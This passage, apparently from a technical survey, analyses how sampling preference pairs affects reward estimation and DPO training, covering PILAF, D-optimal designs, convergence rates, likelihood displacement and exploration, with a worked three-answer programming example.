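*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* mentions that researchers have related estimation error to effective resistance, a quantity from electrical circuits, which gives a convenient way to turn these numbers into errors. If each information value is treated as the conductance of a wire, the variance of an estimated reward gap is the resistance between the two points. A and C are connected directly, with conductance 3.16, and also through B, with a combined conductance of 2.53. The variance is $1/(3.16 + 2.53) = 0.176$, so the standard error is 0.42. For A and B it is only 0.12. If each type were equally likely, the standard error for A and C would be 0.20,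 and matching this with vanilla pairs would take more than four times as many labels.

With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 29%, 29% and 42%, so vanilla pairs give the least precise reward estimate for the type of answer that policy produces most often. An error in this estimate carries over to the trained policy, which gives type C a probability of 32% if the estimate is one standard error too low and 53% if it is one standard error too high.

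The RLHF objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, puts a price on these mistakes. Write $J(\pi)$ for its value under the true reward. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\hat r(y) - r^*(y)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that is optimal for it. Errors count according to how often the *optimal* policy gives each response, whereas vanilla sampling collects labels according to how often the *current* policy does. With 1,000 vanilla pairs, the expected shortfall is 0.022. Perfect knowledge of the rewards would raise the objective from 0.40 to 0.87, so vanilla sampling loses about 5% of the possible gain, and the equal-chance sampler about 1%.

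That loss is modest, but 1,000 labels is a lot to estimate three unknown rewards. The same arithmetic applies if the labels come from 1,000 different prompts, as long as the same three types recur and the reward model recognizes them. A real reward model has to learn about many more qualities of an answer from the same dataset.

### PILAF's answer

Feng and colleagues designed PILAF so that estimation errors would be small where the objective is sensitive to them. Their theorems concern an idealized version called T-PILAF. When it does not draw an ordinary vanilla pair, it draws one response from a version of the current policy $\pi_\theta$ tilted toward high implicit reward, and the other from a version tilted toward low implicit reward. Averaged over the order of the two responses, the chance of a pair is proportional to

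$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}{\sigma(\hat\Delta)\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta)}$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the gap in implicit reward. The numerator is vanilla sampling, and the denominator is the label variance that the current model predicts. Pairs with predictable labels appear more often, which makes up for how little each label says. In the information matrix, the predicted variance in the denominator roughly cancels the true variance.

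What remains is the covariance of the reward gradients. Theorem 4.2 states that the error covariance of the parameters is at most a constant times $\Sigma_\star^{-1}/n$, where

$$\Sigma_\star = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi^*}[\nabla_\theta r^*(x, y)]\big]$$

By Theorem 4.3, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at the optimal policy is $-\Sigma_\star/\beta$. The objective therefore falls fastest in the directions where $\Sigma_\star$ is large, which are also the directions in which the estimate is most precise. As a result, the shortfall $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ is at most about $C_2\, d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $C_2$ is a constant. With 100 parameters and a large $n$, the chance that the shortfall exceeds this bound by more than 50% is under 1%.

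Feng and colleagues say that this efficiency does not depend on details such as the true reward, but the constants do. The proof assumes that the label variance predicted by the current model is never more than $C$ times the true variance. At the start of training, the model predicts a variance of 0.25 for every pair, while the true variance for A and C is 0.045, so $C$ must be at least 5.5. The required $C$ grows exponentially with the reward gap.

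The proof of Theorem 4.2 also has a gap. The calculation leads to the covariance under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, which generated the responses, but the last line replaces it with the covariance under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This is harmless if the two policies are already close. Otherwise the bound needs another constant, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the current policy. For type C at the start of training, the ratio is $0.42/0.05$, or about 8. It can be much larger for long answers. If the optimal policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable, the ratio is almost 14,000.

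The example suggests that having a policy that often produces type C answers matters more than PILAF's tilting. At the start of training, T-PILAF is the same as vanilla sampling and has the same shortfall of 0.022. If the current policy were already optimal, T-PILAF's shortfall would be 0.0050 and that of two vanilla draws from the same policy would be 0.0052, so nearly all the improvement comes from the policy rather than from how the pairs are drawn.

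### Optimal design

Optimal experimental design, a field of statistics much older than RLHF, studies how to choose informative measurements. A D-optimal design chooses the measurements that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region in which the true parameters probably lie. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) applied this to preference labels. In the paper's setting, a researcher has a list of questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and can make at most $n$ queries about them. Each answer has a known feature vector, and its reward is a linear function of the features.

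For questions with two answers, let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the answers to question $i$. The method, which they call Dope, finds the probabilities $w_i$ that maximize

$$\log \det \sum_i w_i\, z_i z_i^\top$$

and draws questions accordingly. The true label variance $p(1-p)$ should appear in the sum, but it depends on the unknown rewards, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with a constant lower bound. This has the advantage that a researcher can compute the whole design before collecting any labels.

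An extension of a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that maximizing the determinant also minimizes the largest prediction variance over all the questions. With $d$ features, an optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different questions, however many there are to choose from. The squared prediction error is then at most on the order of $d^2/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Choosing questions uniformly at random does not guarantee this rate. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example where people score answers directly and only one of $L$ questions involves a certain feature. Uniform choice reaches that question once in every $L$ queries on average, so their bound on the error becomes $dL/n$. With 1,000 questions and three features, this is over 300 times larger. Type C answers pose a similar problem for vanilla sampling, since the most helpful labels come up rarely. However,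 Mukherjee and colleagues note that uniform choice is known to compete well on real problems, where the features may be spread fairly evenly.

In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) derived a D-optimal design for DPO. They assume that the policy is log-linear, meaning that $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\phi(x,y)^\top\theta}$ for known features $\phi$. In a language model, this means treating everything except the last layer as fixed. The information in a pair is then $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, where $\phi_i$ is the feature difference between the two responses. They keep the label variance, $p(1-p)$, in the design. Their algorithm fits the policy to the labels collected so far, uses it to predict the label variance of every remaining pair, labels the pair that would most increase the determinant of the information matrix,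 and repeats.

They prove that the largest error in the log-odds of any preference shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{n}$, which matches the $d^2/n$ rate for squared errors. The proof requires bounded features and a sufficiently diverse set of prompts and responses. Neither group rules out a better method, and Mukherjee and colleagues say so.

In the programming example, these rules can be compared with the others directly. All the numbers below come from the information matrix with 1,000 labels and $\beta = 1$:

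| Sampling rule | A-B pairs | A-C pairs | B-C pairs | Standard error, A-C gap | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, from the reference policy | 350 | 70 | 25 | 0.42 | 0.022 |
| Each type equally likely | 222 | 222 | 222 | 0.20 | 0.0052 |
| Vanilla, from the optimal policy | 167 | 247 | 240 | 0.20 | 0.0052 |
| T-PILAF, from the optimal policy | 85 | 548 | 229 | 0.17 | 0.0050 |
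| D-optimal, ignoring label variance | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.16 | 0.0035 |
| D-optimal, with known label variance | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.0034 |

The last design never compares A with C. Labelers would choose C 95% of the time, so measuring the gaps from A to B and from B to C and adding them is more efficient. But this design requires knowing the rewards in advance, and it barely improves on the one that ignores label variance. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit when labelers compared two answers at a time.

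Both D-optimal designs also beat T-PILAF here, even though only PILAF targets the objective. Feng and colleagues call their sampler optimal, but their statistical theorems give upper bounds on its error and do not rule out better samplers.

D-optimal design can be used with vanilla sampling, because it chooses among pairs that already exist. A researcher could generate 10,000 vanilla pairs, including about 700 A-C pairs and 250 B-C pairs, and label a well-chosen 1,000 of them. This would come close to the D-optimal allocation with the same number of labels, but would require generating ten times as many pairs. It would not help with a good answer that appears in none of the 10,000 pairs.

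### Measuring rewards or ranking responses

D-optimal designs try to estimate all the parameters precisely, which may be more than a reward model needs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the goal should be to predict correctly which response of each pair people prefer. If the confidence interval for a reward gap lies entirely above zero, the order is settled and more labels are wasted, however wide the interval is. They would spend the labels on near-ties, whose intervals still include zero. Their design minimizes the largest value of

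$$\frac{\text{standard error of the gap}}{|\text{true gap}|}$$

over all pairs, and a practical algorithm approximates it using the current estimates.

By this standard, vanilla sampling does well in the example. After 1,000 labels, the estimated gaps are about 1 ± 0.12 for A and B, 3 ± 0.42 for A and C, and 2 ± 0.42 for B and C. Each is more than four standard errors from zero, so the reward model almost certainly has the right order. Similarly, in the ranking bounds of Mukherjee and colleagues, the chance of misordering two answers falls exponentially with $n$ times the squared gap, so the remaining errors mostly involve near-ties.

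Whether the order is enough depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy spreads its probability over all three types, and the sizes of the gaps determine how much each type gets. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the PILAF experiments, the optimal policy gives type C more than 99.99% of the probability. It would do so even if the estimated reward for C were off by 0.42, so the imprecision of the vanilla pairs would have almost no effect on the policy.

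Zhao and Jun's criterion also has a weakness, because it treats every wrong ordering as equally bad. Two answers with rewards of 2.9 and 3.0 are hard to rank, so a design that has to rank them correctly will use many labels on them, even though a policy that picks the wrong one loses only 0.1. Zhao and Jun answer a related point by saying that a reward model should capture fine differences among all the responses, not merely identify a winner. This makes sense if developers will reuse the reward model for other purposes, but it is less convincing if they only want to train one policy.

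## Optimization theory: how vanilla sampling shapes DPO's updates

The estimates in the previous section assume that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. A real DPO run stops after a limited number of steps, so the direction of each step also matters. Feng and colleagues' main objection to vanilla sampling is that it makes DPO's steps differ in direction from the steps that would improve the RLHF objective fastest.

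### The two gradients

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective $J$ equals the policy's average implicit reward, so

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r^*(x, y) - \hat r_\theta(x, y)\big]$$

A small change in $\theta$ changes how often each response appears and also changes its implicit reward. The second effect averages to zero, because probabilities must sum to one. The first gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[(r^* - \hat r_\theta)\nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta]$, which is a covariance. A covariance equals half the average product of the differences between two independent draws, so it is possible to write the gradient in terms of pairs. Let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap of a pair, $\hat\Delta$ its implicit reward gap, and $g = \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x, y_a) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x, y_b)$. Then

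$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y_a, y_b \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta - \hat\Delta)\, g\big]$$

DPO's average push along $g$ from one pair is $\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$, the same difference between true and predicted win rates as in the reward-model loss. With vanilla pairs from the current policy, DPO therefore moves along

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y_a, y_b \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)\big)\, g\big]$$

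Both formulas average over the same pairs and use the same $g$. Apart from a constant, they differ only in that the objective uses the difference between the two gaps, while DPO applies the sigmoid to each gap before subtracting. The sigmoid flattens out, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs with large gaps.

For an untrained policy, every implicit gap is zero and DPO's push is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so the fair comparison is with $\Delta/4$:

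| True reward gap | DPO's push | Linear push, scaled by 1/4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.498 | 1.50 | 33% |

DPO pushes only 10% harder on a pair with a gap of 6 than on a pair with a gap of 3, although the objective would push twice as hard.

In the programming example, suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each type of answer and $\beta = 1$. At the start of training, the gradient of $J$ changes the scores of types A, B and C in the proportions −0.28, +0.15 and +0.13, while DPO changes them in the proportions −0.11, +0.07 and +0.04. DPO favors type B over type C more than it should because most of type C's advantage comes from pairs with a gap of 3. The two directions are slightly misaligned, with an angle of about 6 degrees between them, or 12 degrees if all the rewards are twice as large.

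Following $J$'s gradient exactly would not solve the problem of rare answers either. Type C has by far the highest reward, but its score would still rise more slowly than type B's, because both gradients weight each response by its current probability. The direction of steepest increase is the best direction only for a very small step.

### Correcting for the slope

When the implicit gap is close to the true gap, the difference of sigmoids is roughly

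$$\sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\hat\Delta) \approx \sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta - \hat\Delta)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. To cancel the slope, a sampler can make each pair more common by a factor of $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$. This looks hard to do for a language model, but the inverse slope has a convenient form:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

Multiplying the vanilla probability $\pi_\theta(y_a)\pi_\theta(y_b)$ by the constant 2 gives more vanilla pairs. Multiplying it by $e^{\hat\Delta}$ gives $\pi_\theta(y_a)e^{\hat r(y_a)} \times \pi_\theta(y_b)e^{-\hat r(y_b)}$, so the two responses can be drawn separately, one from a distribution tilted toward high implicit reward and the other from one tilted toward low. The $e^{-\hat\Delta}$ term is the same with the two responses swapped. A mixture of vanilla and tilted pairs therefore has exactly the required proportions.

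This mixture is T-PILAF's sampling rule from the previous section. Its two tilted variants of the current policy are

$$\pi_\theta^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x, y)}}{Z^+(x)}, \qquad \pi_\theta^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\hat r_\theta(x, y)}}{Z^-(x)}$$

where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities sum to one. T-PILAF draws a tilted pair with probability $Z^+Z^-/(1 + Z^+Z^-)$ and otherwise a vanilla pair. It also gives more weight in the loss to prompts with a larger $Z^+Z^-$.

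Tilted pairs always make up at least half the total. If the policy in the programming example were already optimal, they would make up 80%. The upward variant would give a type C answer 89% of the time. The downward variant would be the reference policy itself, which gives a type A answer 70% of the time.

Feng and colleagues prove that with T-PILAF, DPO's gradient is proportional to the gradient of $J$, up to an error that depends on the squared difference between the true and implicit gaps. The correction therefore works best when the policy is nearly right already. For a pair with a true gap of 3, the pushes compare with the linear one as follows:

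| Implicit gap | Vanilla, share of scaled linear push | T-PILAF, share of scaled linear push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 29% | 68% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 81% |
| 4 | 12% | 167% |

At an implicit gap of zero, T-PILAF makes no correction. As the gap approaches 3, DPO with vanilla pairs slows down, while T-PILAF keeps increasing the gap. If the policy overshoots to a gap of 4, T-PILAF's correction is too strong. The constant in the error bound also grows quickly with the size of the rewards. The factor $0.1(1 + e^{2R})$ is about 2 if both true and implicit rewards lie between −1.5 and 1.5, but about 2,200 if they lie between −5 and 5.

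A researcher could get the same average gradient without a new sampler by keeping vanilla pairs and multiplying the loss on each by $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$, treated as a fixed weight. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyzes single-pair updates and similarly finds that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the sigmoid's slope. Weighting adds noise, because a pair with an implicit gap of 6 would count about 100 times as much as a pair with no gap. One surprising label could then dominate an update, whereas T-PILAF spreads the same weight over many labels.

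### From T-PILAF to PILAF

Computing $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ requires an average over all possible responses, so the practical version, PILAF, replaces both with 1. It chooses a vanilla pair or a tilted pair with equal probability for each prompt and drops the weights on prompts.

To generate a tilted response, PILAF adjusts each token in turn. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. With $h_\theta$ for the current policy's logits and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's, PILAF samples from

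$$\text{upward: } (1 + \beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \text{downward: } (1 - \beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\, h_{\text{ref}}$$

The upward variant exaggerates the changes that training made, and the downward variant partly undoes them. At $\beta = 0.1$ both adjustments are small. If training has doubled a token's probability, the upward variant multiplies it by about 1.07 more before renormalizing.

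Feng and colleagues justify replacing $Z^+$ with 1 by arguing that $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ stays close to 1 when $\beta$ is small. Their own results make this doubtful. Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long response, and by the end of their online PILAF run the policy had a KL divergence of 15.4 from the reference, which implies an average implicit reward of about 1.5 and a $Z^+$ of at least 4.6. The fair coin may still be reasonable, since the correct share of tilted pairs depends only on the product $Z^+Z^-$, which is close to 1 if implicit rewards vary little between responses to the same prompt.

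PILAF's token-by-token adjustment is another approximation, because it uses only the current token. Sampling exactly from $\pi_\theta^+$ would also require accounting for the high-reward continuations each token leads to.

PILAF reduces to vanilla sampling at the reference policy, which can do lasting harm. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the available policies do not include the optimal one and DPO's gradient is exactly zero at the reference policy. Online DPO with the PILAF sampler also ends up at the reference policy, even though ordinary RLHF finds a better available policy. The misalignment between the DPO and RLHF gradients then affects where training ends, not only how fast it gets there. If the available policies do include the optimal one, both gradients are zero at that policy, so vanilla sampling can change the path of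 training but not its endpoint.

### How fast the implicit rewards converge

Before PILAF, Shi and colleagues had proposed almost the same mixture. They asked how quickly gradient descent brings the implicit gaps to the true gaps, and compared DPO-Unif, their tabular equal-chance sampler, with two mixtures:

- DPO-Mix-R combines uniform pairs with pairs tilted toward high and low true reward. It is a theoretical device, since nobody knows the true reward.
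- DPO-Mix-P tilts by the implicit reward instead, so a researcher could actually compute it.

They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that training starts at the reference policy, and that each update uses the exact gradient. After $T$ steps, the largest error in any gap is at most $0.588^T$ for DPO-Unif, $0.5^{2^T - 1}$ for DPO-Mix-R and $0.611^{2^T - 1}$ for DPO-Mix-P:

| Steps | DPO-Unif | DPO-Mix-R | DPO-Mix-P |
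|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

The uniform sampler's bound falls by the same factor at every step, which is called linear convergence. The mixed samplers converge quadratically, meaning that the error at each step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

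The difference again comes from the slope of the sigmoid. A learning rate that fully corrects a pair with no reward gap is too small for a pair with a gap of 1, where the slope is about a fifth lower. Under uniform sampling, no single learning rate suits every pair, so some error always remains. A mixed sampler compensates for the lower slopes, so one learning rate works for all pairs. This is essentially Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature of the loss and is known for quadratic convergence.

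Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound, because upper bounds alone cannot show that one method is slower than another. Their example has three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1. For any learning rate in a wide range, there are starting points close to the solution from which DPO-Unif converges only linearly.

DPO-Unif's linear rate can still be quite fast. In this three-response example, starting from a uniform reference policy and using the learning rate from the upper bounds, DPO-Unif and DPO-Mix-P both have a largest error of 0.059 after one step. After three steps, the largest error is 0.0016 with DPO-Unif and below 0.000001 with DPO-Mix-P. After five steps, DPO-Unif's error is about 0.00005, more than a thousand times smaller than its bound guarantees. Few people would notice an error that small in a language model's behavior, so the practical case for mixed samplers depends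 on problems with larger gaps or noisier gradients.

Shi and colleagues partly address noisy gradients. If noise changes each implicit reward by about $s$ per step, and $s$ is below 1/576, DPO-Mix-R and a modified DPO-Mix-P reduce the typical error to at most $14s$ in about $\log(1/s)$ steps. The modified DPO-Mix-P discards many of the tilted pairs with an implicit gap above 1, including about 85% of those with a gap of 3, so that extreme pairs do not destabilize training.

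They leave open whether the uniform sampler does worse under noise. It did in their simulations, but the separation was clearest with exact gradients. The limit on $s$ is also very strict. By a rough calculation, a single win-or-lose label is off by about 0.5 and the update multiplies the average labeling error by about 4, so the noise with $m$ labels per response is around $2/\sqrt{m}$. Getting this below 1/576 takes over a million labels for every response at every step.

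To choose the weighting that replaces equal chances in real language models, Shi and colleagues work out which errors matter. They show that the shortfall in $J$ is at most the average gap error over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Errors about responses that neither policy gives are harmless. This favors a weighting close to the current policy, and their practical sampler mixes vanilla pairs from $\pi_\theta$ with pairs drawn from

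$$\text{upward: } \propto \pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{downward: } \propto \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$$

PILAF's exponents at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 1.1 and −0.1 for the upward variant and 0.9 and 0.1 for the downward one, so this tilt is five times as strong. The share of vanilla pairs is 39% when the largest expected reward gap is set to 1 and 9% when it is set to 3. The convergence theorems don't cover this version, which changes the base distribution, samples token by token and trains a network whose parameters affect many responses at once. Both groups report that their practical samplers beat vanilla sampling in experiments with reward models as labelers.

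### The quality of the sampled responses

Mixed samplers change how DPO uses the policy's responses, but those responses may all be mediocre. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It shows that one DPO step raises the probability of a response if it beats its opponents in the data more often than the current policy predicts, and lowers it if it beats them less often. The change is proportional to this difference in win rates and to how often the response appears, so a response that never appears gets no update. The result assumes that each response has its own parameters.

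In the programming example, an untrained policy predicts a 50% win rate for every response. Against vanilla opponents, type A wins 42% of the time, type B 64% and type C 91%. Type C's win rate is by far the furthest from 50%, but type C appears so rarely that its total effect on the update is smaller than type B's. Even though labelers strongly prefer type C, only 9% of the winning responses are type C, while 59% are type A.

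*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests why the winners matter so much. It analyzes a version of online DPO in which the winners come from a fixed distribution and the losers from the current policy. The gradient is then almost the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the winners, plus a term that keeps the policy near the reference. The losers contribute little because lowering the probability of a policy's own random samples has no effect on average. If the winners are mediocre, collecting new losers online may not help much. Vanilla sampling differs because labels decide which of the policy's responses win, but the winners are still limited to responses the policy already produces.

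To measure the effect of better responses, Kim and colleagues use a simplified model in which a response is a number, the policy is a normal distribution, and the reward is minus the squared distance from a correct answer. They compare vanilla pairs with pairs that match the best of $K$ draws with an ordinary draw. How much the best-of-$K$ pairs help depends on the policy's bias, which is the distance between its average response and the correct answer, measured in standard deviations.

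Picking the best of $K$ responses makes the loss more sharply curved when the bias is large, which generally makes optimization easier. When the bias is small, the best draws cluster around the correct answer and the curvature falls to 75% of its vanilla value or less. Selecting better responses is therefore most useful for a poor policy. Kim and colleagues also compare gradient sizes, but only through upper bounds, which cannot show that either gradient is larger.

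In the same model, a policy trained with vanilla sampling converges to the correct answer if the reference is reset to the current policy after each round and each round reaches the minimum of its loss. The same holds for any sampler that gives every response some probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an initial standard deviation of 1, the first round removes 95% of the initial error. Convergence relies on unlimited data, since a normal distribution covers every possible answer but a finite sample does not.

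In their language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues started with UltraFeedback and replaced the winning responses with ones that a reward model picked from the policy's own samples. The resulting model beat the one trained on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons, and another round raised that win rate to 58.6%. These gains are modest, and the baseline dataset came from many models, so the results provide little evidence about vanilla pairs in particular.

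Vanilla sampling also shows the labeler more of the responses the policy already makes likely. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* finds that skewing the samples further toward those responses makes the policy learned by DPO more concentrated, while shifting them toward a uniform distribution or the lowest-scoring response makes it less concentrated. The theorem covers only small changes to the sampling distribution and combined measures of the gaps between responses, but experiments showed the pattern more broadly.

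### When the two responses are too similar

In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, although the discussion so far could safely assume that a step helps the winner. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winners' average log-probability. The DPO loss can keep improving while this happens, as long as the loser's log-probability falls further than the winner's. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

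Razin and colleagues produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs at the lowest point of training, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

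An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores words by their position on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is also toward "Yes". If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, one such step can change them to 41%, 8% and 51%. The loss improves because "No" is now over five times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, but the most likely answer is now "Yes", the opposite of what the labeler wanted.

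For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes before predicting each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the winner and the loser, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probabilities of the preferred responses fell. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

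This is a particular concern for vanilla sampling, since two responses drawn from one policy are often very similar. Razin and colleagues tested it by trying to train two models to refuse more unsafe requests. They drew two responses per prompt from the model itself and labeled refusals as better, with a reward model breaking ties. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO instead lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

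Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less. DPO on pairs from a diverse set of models, with human labels, did not cause displacement.

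These are small models with a narrow training goal. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction-following, where displacement may be mostly benign. Displacement may matter more on tasks where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning.

Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the winner's probability rose and the loser's fell, as expected. Displacement appeared when they used a whole dataset, and they attribute part of it to updates for one response also affecting responses with similar meanings. The one-word experiments show that displacement can occur without a large dataset, at least over a longer training run. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*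 (2026) traces a significant part of the effect to outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply, and reduces it by adding a regularizing term to the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty that avoid the problem, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the optimization procedure.

Those remedies would let researchers keep using vanilla pairs. Filtering by CHES score discards most of the generated pairs. The score depends on which response wins, but a researcher could compute it for both outcomes before asking a labeler, so filtering need not waste labels. Sampling new pairs during training might also help, because a model that started complying with unsafe requests would produce compliant responses for the labeler to reject. The refusal experiments do not test this because they used pairs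 generated once, before training.

Displacement also complicates Zhao and Jun's advice to focus labeling on near-ties. In many near-tied vanilla pairs, the two responses are almost identical. These pairs are of little use for training a reward model, and for DPO they may be worse than no data.

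## Exploration theory: whether vanilla sampling finds good responses

Vanilla sampling shows labelers only what the policy already produces. If a much better response exists but the policy gives it once in a million attempts, labelers will probably never see it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, 2024) call this passive exploration, because new responses come only from the policy's own randomness. They hope that RLHF could eventually produce abilities beyond those of people, since checking a proof or a program is often easier than writing one. But a policy is unlikely to write a new and correct proof by chance.

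### How much a policy loses by missing a response

Suppose a prompt has an ordinary response with a reward of 0 and a good one with a reward of 1, which the reference policy gives with probability $p$. Until the good response appears, every vanilla pair compares the ordinary response with itself. The labels carry no information, so DPO has no reason to move the policy. A pair contains the good response with probability of about $2p$, so the wait is about $1/(2p)$ pairs. If the policy then became optimal, the RLHF objective $J$ would rise from $p$ to $\beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$:

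| Chance of the good response | Average wait, in pairs | Possible gain in $J$, $\beta = 0.1$ | Possible gain in $J$, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.002 | 0.86 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-million response is hardly worth finding, because the KL penalty for making it common would cancel nearly all of its reward. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is weak, and a policy that misses the response gives up most of what it could have gained. (Most prompts get only a few labeled pairs, so in practice a policy would have to learn what makes the response good from other prompts.)

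Xie and colleagues prove a result of this kind for online DPO that samples both responses from the current policy and adds one new pair per round. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. They add that the same holds for iterative and offline DPO. The number of rounds is exponential in $1/\beta$, but the 8 in the exponent keeps it small unless $\beta$ is very small. The theorem covers about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ but only six at $\beta = 0.05$, and it does not apply at $\beta = 0.1$.

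### Regret and coverage

Theorists measure the cost of slow learning by regret, the total shortfall of all the policies used along the way:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

A policy that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. If the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, regret grows like $2\sqrt{T}$, which is 200 after 10,000 rounds. If the shortfall shrinks like $1/t$, regret grows like $\log T$, which is about 10 after the same number of rounds.

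How fast the shortfall can shrink depends on coverage. A simple measure of coverage is the largest value of $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all responses, which is large if the optimal policy often gives a response that the reference rarely gives. This value is about a million in the last row of the table, where $\beta = 0.01$.

Poor coverage by the reference doesn't mean that the problem is hard for every sampler. Xie and colleagues use a quantity called coverability, which asks how well the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$ would cover all the policies in the class $\Pi$ that the developer might end up with:

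$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

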